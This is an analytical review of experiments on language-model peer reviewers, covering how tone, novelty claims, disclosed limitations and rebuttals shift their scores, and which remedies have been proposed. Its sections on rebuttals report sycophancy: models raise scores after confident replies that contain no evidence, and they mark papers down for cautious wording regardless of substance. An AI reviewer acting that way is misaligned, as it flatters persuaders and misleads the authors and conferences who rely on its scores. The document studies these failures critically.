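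This null result could mean that the two versions were too similar to tell apart. To check, the team instructed the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Gemma also showed clear preferences. Those four models could evidently detect the difference, but it did not significantly affect their choices without the instruction. Qwen and GLM showed no significant preference even with the instruction, so their null results are less informative.

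The finding is reassuring for researchers who write correct but plain English, though it doesn't cover papers with language errors. In a 2020 experiment cited by Vasu and colleagues, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues found preliminary evidence that people rated the same scientific content lower when it was written in non-native-like English. That experiment used only abstracts.

The team combined the two kinds of rewriting on a smaller set of 126 papers. All six models preferred confident non-native English to cautious native English, four of them significantly, so certainty mattered more than fluency.

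### Penalty for caution or reward for confidence

Vasu and colleagues conclude that reviewers "systematically reward confident rhetoric". But a model that penalized caution and didn't care about confidence would also prefer the confident version. To separate the two, one needs the score of a paper with ordinary wording. The team reports average ratings for the originals and for all four rewrites:

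| Reviewer | Original | Native / non-native | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 / 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.2 / 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.0 / 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.2 / 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

Every model scored the cautious version significantly lower than the original, by 0.07 to 0.94 points. Only GPT-5.5 (by 0.07 points) and Gemma (by 0.12 points) scored the confident version significantly higher than the original. Claude Sonnet and Gemini scored it significantly lower.

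The original isn't an ideal baseline, because rewriting can change a score whatever the tone. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score of human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a language model polished 40% of the text. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, however, all four rewrites by Opus 5 scored at least half a point below the original, so tone can't be the main reason for the drop. One possible cause is that Opus 5 was instructed to delete every mention of an appendix.

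The native and non-native rewrites make a better baseline because Opus 5 produced them under the same basic rules, and they contain about as many boosters as the originals and only slightly more hedges. With every model, the confident version scored within about 0.1 points of these rewrites, and the cautious version scored 0.1 to 0.8 points below them. On these numbers, the preference for confident wording comes almost entirely from models marking down cautious wording.

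Wang and colleagues had already come close to this conclusion with the same 100 papers they used in their prestige test. They wrote cautious, neutral and bold versions of each paper's key claims and compared the scores with those of the original text.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

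Cautious wording lowered scores by an average of 0.39 points, and by as much for the best papers as for rejected ones. Scores hardly changed for the neutral version, so rephrasing the claims did not in itself lower them. *Style over Substance?* lacks this valuable control.

In Wang and colleagues' results, bold wording lowered scores from both models by a statistically significant amount. GPT 5.1 deducted almost as much for bold wording as for cautious wording, while Gemini 2.5 mainly penalized caution. They describe the bold scores as nearly identical to the originals and conclude that the models penalize uncertainty but don't reward confidence. They are right that the models don't reward confidence, but their conclusion omits the penalty for bold wording.

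One plausible reason is that GPT models object to overclaiming more often. In reviews of ICLR 2027 submissions, Guo found that GPT models criticized claims for exceeding the evidence in 50% to 79% of reviews, compared with 17% to 33% for Gemini models. Guo studied later models than Wang and colleagues did, so the match is only suggestive.

Both experiments found a penalty for cautious wording, which appeared in all eight models. Neither found much reward for confident wording, with small gains only for GPT-5.5 and Gemma.

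### How much the rewrites changed

The confident and cautious versions in *Style over Substance?* were not equally far from the original. This is the average number of hedges and boosters per 1,000 words:

| Version | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Confident | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cautious | 13.6 | 0.7 |

In an 8,000-word paper, the cautious rewrite would raise the number of hedges from 12 to about 109, while the confident rewrite would raise the number of boosters from 15 to about 26. The cautious version scored lower partly because it changed the wording much more. For GPT-5.5, the confident version gained as much as the cautious version lost (0.07 points), though its wording changed less than a sixth as much. A bolder rewrite might have gained more, or lost points for overclaiming, as the bold versions did in the test by Wang and colleagues. Comparing several levels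 of hedging with equally large increases in boosters would settle this.

Few authors use as many as 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, and there is no sign of a penalty at levels closer to normal. The native rewrites had 2.3 hedges per 1,000 words and the non-native ones 1.5, yet their scores were almost the same. The two versions also differ in other ways, which could hide a small effect.

Vasu and colleagues used several automatic measures to check that the rewrites kept the scientific content. Two of them, based on similar meaning and shared vocabulary, gave every rewrite at least 0.99 out of 1. These measures mostly detect a change of subject, and adding "may" before a verb would barely affect their scores. A stricter measure, AlignScore, estimates whether the statements in one text are consistent with those in another. The confident version scored 0.965 and the cautious one 0.895, the lowest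 of the four rewrites.

The amount of rewriting doesn't explain the cautious version's low score. Opus 5 left 72% of sentences unchanged in that version but only 57% in the native version, which still scored 0.963. When the team deleted the hedges and boosters before comparing the texts, the cautious version's score rose to 0.935. The hedges therefore account for just over half of its gap with the confident version, and other changes account for the rest. AlignScore doesn't measure whether those other changes matter scientifically. A lower score for the hedges is reasonable, since "the filter may reduce errors" is a weaker statement than "the filter reduces errors".

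Vasu and colleagues illustrate the method with passages from their own article, and some of the changes alter the meaning as well as the tone. In the cautious version, "evaluate" becomes "attempt to assess", which implies that the team may not have succeeded. The largest effect in the results is said to "appear to occur" for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the numbers follow immediately. Careful researchers hedge their interpretations but not the numbers they report, so a reviewer could fairly find this wording odd. The confident version also alters the meaning in one place, where the statement that papers in different styles "also differ" in content becomes the stronger claim that they "invariably differ".

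The team then tried to separate hedges from boosters by editing the finished rewrites with dictionaries and simple rules. Each cell shows the percentage of papers on which the edited version scored higher, then the percentage on which it scored lower.

| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
| Remove the added boosters from the confident version | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
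| Add boosters to the cautious version | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Removing boosters made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet, which again suggests that boosters do little to raise scores. Adding hedges lowered the scores given by all three models, and Vasu and colleagues take this as further evidence of a penalty for hedging.

But adding boosters also lowered all three models' scores, and for GPT-5.5 and Gemini it did so about as often as adding hedges. Only Claude Sonnet responded much more strongly to hedges than to boosters. Inserting words by rule may produce clumsy or contradictory sentences, and the reviewers may be reacting to those. The evidence for a penalty on hedging is better in the full rewrites, where Opus 5 could fit the hedges into the sentences, and in the test with a neutral control.

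### Changes in the arguments raised

Wording also changed what the reviewers wrote about the papers. Vasu and colleagues had another model, Gemma 4, label each piece of praise and criticism by topic. The confident versions received more favourable comments on presentation, methodology, theory and contribution. Comments on presentation changed the most, but those changes were almost unrelated to changes in the overall rating.

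In the separate marks for each criterion, all six models tended to rate the confident version higher for soundness, significance and evidence. The experiments and results were meant to be the same in both versions, so the models were treating confident writing as a sign of better science, or cautious writing as a sign of worse science. A lower mark for evidence would be expected if a model treats hedges as the authors' own judgement of their evidence, but it could also come from a simple bias against hedging, and the experiment can't separate the two.

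A test outside peer review comes closer to separating them. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), five models were given the right answers to factual questions and judged whether other answers were correct, so a phrase such as "I'm not sure" added no useful information. But Llama 3 8B accepted only 47.8% of one set of correct answers when they contained such a phrase, compared with 95.0% of the plain versions and 90.1% of versions with a confident phrase. Human judges based their decisions on whether the answer was correct.

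Plain wording did best, confident wording slightly worse and uncertain wording worst, the same order Wang and colleagues found for papers. At least some models therefore mark down uncertain wording even when it carries no information. The much larger Llama 3 70B accepted 91.8% of the uncertain answers and 94.8% of the plain ones, so the problem may be smaller in more capable models. Judging a short answer against a key is also far easier than judging a paper.

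### Limitations that authors disclose

Authors can also express caution by listing the weaknesses of their work, as many conferences encourage. Ye and colleagues collected 500 papers with explicit statements of limitations and measured how many of the same points appeared in the reviews. The overlap was 4.5 times as large for GPT-4o's reviews as for human ones. Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen 2.5 72B also repeated the stated limitations more than human reviewers did.

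One of their examples is a paper on a method for fine-tuning language models. Its authors acknowledged that they relied on a single main measure, did not test the largest models on all datasets, used fixed settings in most runs, and couldn't fully explain why the method worked. The model's review listed all four points as weaknesses.

Ye and colleagues think authors could use this to manipulate reviews. Authors could disclose a weakness that is easy to fix, such as a missing dataset, run the experiment during review, and have an answer ready when the model raises the point. Honest authors risk giving the model arguments against their own paper. An author who hides a serious problem may avoid criticism for it, since the models Alharbi tested missed most of the planted errors.

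But Ye and colleagues measured only whether reviewers repeated limitations, not whether they lowered scores for them. Li and colleagues did look at scores, and found that human-written papers with more words such as "risk", "bias" and "limitations" in the abstract received lower scores from a reviewer based on DeepSeek-R1. This is weak evidence of a penalty for candour, because such words often describe a paper's topic rather than its faults. Among papers written by a language model, scores rose with the number of these words.

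The most direct test found no penalty for stating limitations and negative results. Guo deleted these statements from 21 papers, typically about 1,300 characters, and deleted the same amount of background text from another copy of each paper for comparison. The models estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions. Removing the limitations changed the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra by −1.1 percentile points on average (95% interval −2.5 to +0.1) and those of Claude Opus 5.5 by −1.4 (−4.0 to +0.8). If anything, the papers did slightly worse without their limitations. Opus 5.5 rated the same four papers as acceptable in both versions.

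Claude models from Opus 5 onwards listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 50% to 67% of their reviews, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6. Authors may therefore lose less by stating limitations openly than by hedging every claim. That comparison is uncertain, because neither of the two experiments on wording included the models that Guo used to test limitations, and 21 papers is a small sample.

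## Claims of novelty and importance

Authors also choose how strongly to claim that their work is new and important. A reviewer can check a claim about accuracy against the paper's own tables, but has to check "we are the first to do this" against other people's papers. One earlier paper that did the same thing refutes the claim. A search that finds nothing makes the claim more plausible but doesn't prove it, since the search may have missed something.

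A language model that reads only the submitted paper must judge its novelty from what the model learned in training, which may be out of date, and from the authors' account of related research. Importance is even harder to check, because it depends partly on what other researchers later do with the result. The model may have little evidence of either except the authors' own claims.

### Novelty phrases in 99,245 articles

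Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 journal articles that universities submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, the UK's national assessment of research quality. Three ChatGPT models had scored each article several times on the REF's 1-to-4 scale from only its title and abstract.

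To find claims of novelty, Kousha and Thelwall extracted 30,303 common three-word phrases from the abstracts. Gemma 3 12B picked out 810 that might signal such a claim. The two researchers judged these separately and kept the 282 that both considered clear, such as "the first attempt" and "an innovative approach". At least one of the 282 appeared in 17.5% of abstracts.

Abstracts with a novelty phrase scored higher in all four of the REF's broad subject panels, by 0.080 points in health and life sciences and up to 0.106 in the social sciences. That is about 3% of the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores. GPT-5 mini had also scored originality, significance and rigour separately, and the difference was mainly in originality:

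| Panel | Originality | Significance | Rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and life sciences | +0.116 | +0.023 | +0.002 |
| Engineering, physical sciences and mathematics | +0.103 | +0.027 | −0.009 |
| Arts and humanities | +0.074 | +0.053 | +0.037 |

In the social sciences, the originality difference was 0.133, again the largest of the three. The originality difference was also the largest in 30 of the 34 fields. The other four are arts and humanities fields, each with only 11 to 57 abstracts that contained a novelty phrase.

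This association doesn't show that the phrases raised the scores. People who have done something new have more reason to say so, and a model that recognised original work from the rest of the abstract would produce the same result. The table can't separate these two explanations, because both predict a difference mainly in originality. It does count against some other explanations, such as abstract length. Longer abstracts have more room for a novelty phrase and tend to get higher ChatGPT scores, but length alone would probably have raised the marks for rigour too.

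The scores for individual phrases give a slight hint that the models responded to more than the words. Abstracts containing "report the first" scored 0.348 points higher for originality than other abstracts with novelty phrases, while those containing "the first time" scored only 0.106 higher. A model that just rewarded claims of being first should score both about equally. But the two phrases may be common in different fields, and Kousha and Thelwall didn't check how each one was used in context.

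They also compared ChatGPT's rankings with expert judgement. The REF had deleted its scores for individual articles, so they used the average score of the department that submitted each one. In 33 of 34 fields, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases higher, relative to this average, than articles without them. The difference was significant in 26 fields.

An accurate scorer could also produce that result, so it doesn't establish that ChatGPT overrates such articles. Suppose a department submits two articles that deserve 2.5 and 3.5, so its average is 3. An accurate scorer gives the second article 3.5, half a point above the average. If only that article contains a novelty phrase, the phrase will seem to have inflated its score. Kousha and Thelwall accept that department averages can't show whether ChatGPT is more sensitive to the phrases than individual experts are.

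Evidence from grant review suggests that a model can also fail to favour work that people recognise as novel. Machado had ChatGPT-4o compare 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund in pairs. Human assessors were more likely to fund the proposals that human reviewers had rated as more novel, but ChatGPT-4o was no more likely to prefer them.

### Making the same paper sound more or less novel

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the research in each paper the same and changed only the writing. (This is a different team from the one behind *LLM-REVal*.) They used 120 anonymized ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in twelve ways, changing one of six aspects of the writing in one of two directions. For novelty, one version stated the claims that the paper supported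 more assertively, and the other stated them more cautiously.

Five models then scored the papers from 1 to 10: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. None could search the web. GPT-5 mini's knowledge ended in May 2024, about sixteen months before the submission deadline, so it had to rely almost entirely on the authors' claims about what was new in that period.

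The table shows the average change from the original score under an ordinary review prompt. The last column is the gap between the two versions.

| Aspect of the writing | Stronger version | Weaker version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.13 | −0.34 | 0.47 |
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.20 | −0.26 | 0.46 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.15 | −0.27 | 0.42 |
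| Prominence of the list of contributions | +0.16 | +0.05 | 0.11 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.13 | +0.03 | 0.10 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The models responded mainly to how new, successful and widely applicable the work sounded. Listing the contributions more prominently had much less effect, and fancier vocabulary had hardly any.

Cautious novelty claims lowered scores about two and a half times as much as assertive ones raised them, much like the penalty for hedging. The gain of 0.13 may not come from the assertiveness, because rewriting the technical language in either direction also raised scores, which suggests that being rewritten can help a paper a little. The gap between the assertive and cautious versions is a safer measure, since a model rewrote both.

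Assertive novelty claims raised the share of ratings at 6 or above by 12 percentage points compared with cautious ones, averaged over this prompt and a stricter one. They also affected the marks for contribution and soundness more than the mark for presentation. A different mark for contribution is understandable if the reviewer believes the claim, but a different mark for soundness is harder to justify, because soundness concerns the methods, which were supposed to be identical.

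The size of these effects depends on the models. The novelty gap was 0.55 points with Opus 4.8 as the rewriter and 0.39 with GPT-5.5, probably because Opus made stronger changes. Among the reviewers, GPT-5.5's scores moved less than most, while Sonnet 5 scored rewritten papers 0.22 points below the originals on average, whatever the change. The rewriters could also edit captions and tables, and the automatic checks covered only items such as citations, equations and labels, so some changes may have affected the content.

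Papers that people had rated highly were no more resistant to the effects of rewriting than the rest. The model's own first score seemed to matter much more, since low scores tended to rise after a rewrite and high ones tended to fall. Much of this could be chance, because most versions received one review from each model, and a paper that was unlucky the first time will usually do better the second time even if the text is unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Because of it, their result isn't good evidence that rewriting helps weak papers most.

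In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They revised only the presentation of more than 500 preprints, and scores from three reviewer models rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. Like several other teams, they searched for revisions that raised the score, so the increase reflects what a determined author might achieve rather than the effect of an ordinary bold abstract. But scores usually levelled off at 5.0 to 5.5 when a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, such as testing on a single dataset.

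### Stricter prompts and verification prompts

A remedy for the effect of persuasive wording, whether in novelty claims or in tone, should shrink the score gap between two versions of a paper that differ only in that wording. Most of the evidence on proposed remedies is instead about whether they make scores harsher, improve agreement with people or find more errors.

Li and colleagues' stricter prompt is an exception, because they used it on every version of every paper. They told the reviewer to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average scores fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, closer to the human average of 4.78 for these papers. Across the five models, the typical distance between a model's rating of an original paper and the human average fell from about 1.9 points to 1.3.

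The strict prompt didn't make the models less sensitive to wording. Li and colleagues conclude that it had no consistent effect on this sensitivity, partly because the average effect of a rewrite hardly changed (+0.003 points under the ordinary prompt and +0.020 under the strict one). But that average combines the stronger and weaker versions, so gains and losses cancel out, and it would stay near zero even if both doubled.

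The gaps between versions are more informative, and some of them grew under the strict prompt. The novelty gap rose from 0.47 to 0.61 points, and the gap for emphasis on favourable results rose from 0.46 to 0.72. The gap for breadth of claims stayed about the same, at 0.43. Li and colleagues don't test whether these increases are larger than chance, and lower scores leave more room to rise. Still, there is no sign that the instruction reduced the bias. A model told to demand evidence may give more credit to a paper that describes its evidence in stronger terms.

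Alharbi tested a verification prompt that nearly doubled the share of planted errors that models found. It might also help them notice overclaiming, because some of those errors were exaggerations. In one example, the claim that a method "performs comparably to prior methods" became the claim that it "consistently surpasses all prior methods".

But Alharbi tested this prompt only on papers with planted errors, and measured how many the models found. The experiment didn't compare boldly worded sound papers with cautiously worded ones, so it shows that the prompt improves error detection, not that it reduces wording bias. Checking a paper against itself also can't show whether someone else did the work first.

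### Score anchors

Another idea is to give the model a reference score, or anchor, before it writes the review. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) tested anchors on 98 health research outputs that specialists had scored from 1 to 4 for a university's internal REF-style assessment. Two Llama models and one Falcon model reviewed each output with and without an anchor.

Anchors made the scores more accurate in all seven combinations of model and prompt. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, matched the human score for 63.9% of outputs without an anchor and 84.4% with one. The smallest improvement was from 49.0% to 55.1%.

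However, the anchor was the human score itself, rounded to a whole number. A conference that already had that score would have little need for the model's, so in practice the anchor would have to be less reliable. Preiss and Yang also tried every anchor from 1 to 4 on each output, and the final score matched the anchor in 32% of cases. A model that always gave the same score would match it 25% of the time, so the anchor often had little effect on these models' scores.

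In the main setting, the anchor corrected 38 of 82 scores that had been too high. The reviews with corrected scores usually contained less language about novelty and world-leading quality than before, while reviews whose scores stayed too high contained slightly more. The experiment can't show whether the model rated the novelty lower and therefore reduced the score, or adopted the lower score and wrote a review to match.

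Preiss and Yang also measured how well the models' points covered those of the human reviewers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage of the human reasons for a higher score was almost 0.8 for papers the models had underrated, but coverage of the human reasons for a lower score was only a little over 0.2 for papers they had overrated. An anchor can lower an inflated score without supplying the missing criticisms. The experiment didn't change the wording of any paper, so it shows only that anchors improve accuracy when the right answer is available in advance.

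### Comparing claims with the paper's evidence

Software can check for overclaiming separately from the review. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction and looks for supporting text, figures and tables in the rest of the paper. It then gives each claim an overstatement score from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), with a short explanation.

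Eight language models annotated 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers to provide training and test data. They scored each claim for overstatement from the paper alone, and again after reading each peer review. Seeing a review raised the score by an average of only 0.028. As a check, two researchers with doctoral-level training rated 30 of the claims. Their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is encouraging, but 30 claims is a small sample.

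This system compares the strength of a claim with particular evidence, which is closer to what a reviewer should do than following a general instruction to ignore presentation. A bold claim with good evidence should get a low overstatement score. James and colleagues measured how well the system detects exaggeration, but they didn't test whether a reviewer that receives its output becomes less sensitive to wording.

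The system would probably solve only part of the problem. It looks for overstated claims, but the largest wording effects come from models marking down claims that are too modest. It would also have to flag understatement to help authors who undersell their work. And because its evidence comes from the same paper, it might catch "works on all images" after a test on one dataset, but it cannot refute "the first method of its kind".

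### Searching earlier work

Checking that last claim requires a search. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) designed a system that extracts a submission's main content, retrieves and summarizes related papers, and compares the submission with them. Its conclusions about novelty agreed with those of human reviewers 75.3% of the time on 182 ICLR 2025 submissions.

Later systems make the comparison more detailed. *OpenNovelty* (2026) compares each claimed contribution with the full text of earlier papers and attaches the evidence to each judgement. Preliminary analysis suggests it can find closely related work that authors overlooked. *NoveltyScope* (2026) uses four scoring roles to place a paper on a five-level scale of novelty. On 50 test samples, its scores had a smaller average error than those of a single model.

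Search can also help check a reviewer's comments on novelty. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for language-model reviewers, includes a procedure that extracts these comments from a review and retrieves earlier papers. A model then judges whether those papers support or contradict the comments, with more weight given to the more relevant papers. The procedure uses only the abstract and introduction of the reviewed paper and the titles and abstracts of the others, so it still compares how different authors describe their work, and a misleading abstract could affect the result.

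These systems address the cause of the problem by supplying evidence that the submitted paper lacks. Their reported evaluations measure agreement with people, accuracy or the ability to find related work, but not how much the novelty gap shrinks when a reviewer can search. Agreement with human reviewers is also an imperfect target if bold claims sway people too.

A language model may misjudge novelty even when it has the relevant earlier papers. In a study by Huang and colleagues that Kousha and Thelwall cite, six models judged the originality of 965 biomedical papers and received five earlier related papers for each. They could distinguish levels of originality to some extent but were too lenient. A search can also miss the decisive paper, and an assertive author may make it harder to find by describing old work in new terms.

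### Scoring a neutral restatement

A conference could also have one model restate every paper in plain language, without promotional phrases or unnecessary hedges, and have another model score the restatement. If the bold and cautious versions of a paper produced the same restatement, the difference in wording could no longer affect the score.

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang and colleagues rewrote papers in neutral language, and the scores hardly changed. This gives indirect support for neutral rewriting as a remedy. However, they rewrote the original papers, not the bold and cautious versions, so their result suggests that the remedy does little harm on average but doesn't show that it removes the bias.

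A direct test would start with the assertive and cautious versions, restate both, and compare the gaps:

$$\text{share of bias removed} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restated}}}{D_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *D* is the average score of the assertive versions minus that of the cautious ones. For example, if restating the papers reduced the novelty gap from 0.47 points to 0.10, it would have removed 79% of the bias.

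Deciding what "neutral" means is the hard part. A model given only "the filter may reduce errors" can't determine whether "may" reflects weak evidence or a modest author. It has to read the results, which is part of the reviewer's work, and it can make the same mistakes as a reviewer. For novelty, deleting "the first" would hide a claim that someone should check. It would be better to list such claims plainly, search for earlier work on each, and give the reviewer the search results.

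Restating whole papers also costs more than reviewing them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, rewriting a full paper cost about $5 on average, compared with less than 20 cents for a review. A conference could restate only the abstract and introduction, but the rest of the paper would keep the authors' wording.

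## Score changes after author rebuttals

Authors can also try to persuade a reviewer after the review, in a rebuttal. Some rebuttals are right, so ignoring them all is not a solution. A good reviewer raises the score when authors answer an objection and leaves it unchanged when they only assert that the objection is wrong.

Suppose a reviewer objects that the authors tested an image filter on only one dataset. The authors can answer the objection by reporting results from three more datasets or by pointing to an appendix that already contains those results, so a sound reply doesn't have to include anything new. They don't answer it if they only assert that one dataset is enough, without a source or argument.

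The share of scores that a reviewer raises doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell such replies apart. The useful quantity is the average change after sound replies minus the average change after evidence-free ones:

$$G = \bar{\Delta}_{\text{sound}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{empty}}$$

In this invented example, two reviewers each read 50 sound replies and 50 empty ones, and every increase is one point.

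| Reviewer | Raised after a sound reply | Raised after an empty reply | Raised overall | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| B | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

Both reviewers raise half of their scores, by the same average amount, but B might as well toss a coin.

### Confident replies without evidence

Wang and colleagues measured how scores changed after rebuttals that offered no new evidence, using the same 100 papers and two models as in their prestige test. After each model criticised a paper, a program generated a confident reply disputing the criticism, and the model then scored the paper again.

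Gemini 2.5 raised its scores by 0.42 points on average (95% interval 0.35 to 0.48) and GPT 5.1 by 0.65 (0.58 to 0.71). According to the article's main text, 81% of papers gained points and none lost any, but the share that gained is given as 89% in a figure caption. With either percentage, the papers that gained rose by about 0.6 points on average, which would change the decision only for those fairly close to the cut-off.

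Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please a person at the expense of accuracy. But they describe no control in which the model scored the paper again without a reply. Random variation can't explain the result, because it would have lowered some scores. A second request might still raise scores, for example if the model treats it as a sign that the first score was too low. If asking again added 0.3 points, the reply would account for only about 0.2 of the average 0.53-point gain. A conference that used this procedure would get inflated scores either way, but the right remedy depends on the cause.

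The experiment also had no sound replies, so it measures only one half of *G*. These models still distinguish sound replies from unsound ones fairly well if they raise scores by 1.5 points after a sound reply, but not at all if they raise them by only 0.5 points.

Some of the increases could be deserved, since a model's first criticism may be wrong and a rebuttal may prompt it to look again. If so, the best papers should gain most, because more of the criticism of them is probably mistaken. Wang and colleagues found that rejected papers gained as much as those chosen for oral presentation, which suggests that the models did little to recheck their criticism.

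In *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues had a reviewer model rescore rejected papers after revisions based on its reviews. Its scores rose by an average of 0.36 points for 35 human-written papers and 0.30 points for 22 papers written by a language model. Some of this gain may be chance, because the papers started with low scores. An empty reply to Gemini 2.5 or GPT 5.1 raised scores by at least as much as these revisions did, but the comparison is rough because the models and papers were different.

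### Simulated rebuttals in ReviewerToo

In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) tested whether rebuttals make a model's decisions better or worse. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b play several reviewer roles and review 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025. The "theorist" focused on formal rigour, the "empiricist" on experiments and the "pedagogical" reviewer on clarity. Another copy of the model played the author and wrote one reply to all the reviews, and the reviewers could then respond.

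The team measured agreement with ICLR's decisions by F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. This table compares reviewers that had conference guidelines and a literature summary with the same reviewers after a rebuttal:

| Reviewer | F1 | Accepts among papers ICLR accepted | Accepts among papers ICLR rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 71.9 → 63.6 | 76.0% → 88.0% | 31.6% → 55.5% |
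| Pedagogical | 68.2 → 63.0 | 48.7% → 76.3% | 11.2% → 50.2% |
| Empiricist | 70.7 → 60.4 | 45.4% → 73.5% | 12.9% → 51.5% |

The article labels the figures underlying the last two columns as false-positive and false-negative rates, but they match its other results only if they are the shares of accepted and rejected papers that the reviewer got right. The empiricist's starting F1 also looks too high, since the article's main results give 65.3 for the same reviewer. Its F1 probably fell by about 5 points instead of 10. On this reading, plain accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points for all three reviewers, to between 60% and 64%.

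All three accepted many more papers after the rebuttal, and the increase was larger among papers that ICLR had rejected. Part of this is a general shift towards leniency, which a conference could correct by raising its cut-off. To see whether anything else changed, one can calculate *d′*, a standard measure of how well a judge separates two groups regardless of how lenient the judge is:

$$d' = z(\text{accept rate, good papers}) - z(\text{accept rate, bad papers})$$

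Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and a *d′* of 0 means that the judge can't separate the groups. With ICLR's decisions taken as correct, *d′* fell from 1.19 to 1.04 for the theorist, from 1.18 to 0.71 for the pedagogical reviewer and from 1.02 to 0.59 for the empiricist. So the reviewers became both more lenient and worse at telling the papers apart, and a higher cut-off would fix only the leniency.

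Sahu and colleagues tentatively suggest that sycophancy is responsible, because the reviewers may assume that the replies come from real people. Another plausible explanation is that the reviewers gave credit for promised experiments and so accepted too many weak papers. The simulated author could clarify points and offer revisions, such as extra experiments or released code, but it had no new results to report. ICLR made its decisions after the real authors had replied, sometimes with new data, so the simulated replies were a poor substitute for the information the conference had.

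Rebuttals apparently mattered much less in an earlier simulation, a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) cites that study as showing that rebuttals played a limited role, and omits them from its own design. How much a simulated rebuttal matters probably depends a lot on the model and on what the simulated author can offer.

### Telling sound replies from empty ones

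Wang and colleagues cite a study by Fanous and colleagues that shows why the two kinds of reply should be counted separately. Models gave in to a challenge in 58% of cases but switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 15%, so about three-quarters of the changes were not harmful.

Kim and Khashabi (2025) designed the experiment in *Challenging the Evaluator* around this distinction. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and challenged each answer with a conflicting one from another model. The first answer was right about half the time, and when it was wrong, the challenging answer was right. They defined one rate for how often a model gave in when it had been right and another for when it had been wrong. The difference between these rates is the equivalent of *G* for this task.

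The models accepted a challenge more often when it came from a user in conversation than when they had to choose between the two answers side by side. A detailed argument persuaded them more than a bare answer, even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual objections also swayed them more than formal ones, even when the casual ones gave little or no justification. These results make sycophancy a more credible explanation for what Wang and colleagues found, but they come from multiple-choice questions, which have definite answers, unlike the scoring of a paper.

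Three evaluations from 2026 compare good arguments with bad ones more directly:

- *Rebuttal Bench*, a set of tasks in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), uses real reviews and replies from journals that publish them. A model must label each concern as resolved, partially resolved, not resolved or deflected, and identify the type of evidence in the reply. Some replies offer a weaker laboratory test than the one the reviewer requested. In others the reviewer later declared satisfaction, and the model must not treat that as proof.
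- *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asks models to judge whether a reply would change the view expressed in a post, either as the person who wrote the post or as an outside observer. It counts correct and false predictions of persuasion separately. Its standard is whether the reply persuaded the original poster, who may have been wrong to change their mind.
- *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) had 14 models judge answers with and without a supporting explanation. Plausible explanations reduced the rejection of wrong answers by about 13 percentage points on average.

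In the multimodal experiment, an explanation written to persuade worked no better than a plain one. The reductions were 12.5 points for deliberate persuasion, 12.7 for a plain explanation and 13.8 for step-by-step reasoning. Open models were more vulnerable, with reductions of about 20 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, so Wang and colleagues' findings for Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 may not apply to later models. But a judge that became stricter about all answers, including correct ones, would also reject more wrong answers.

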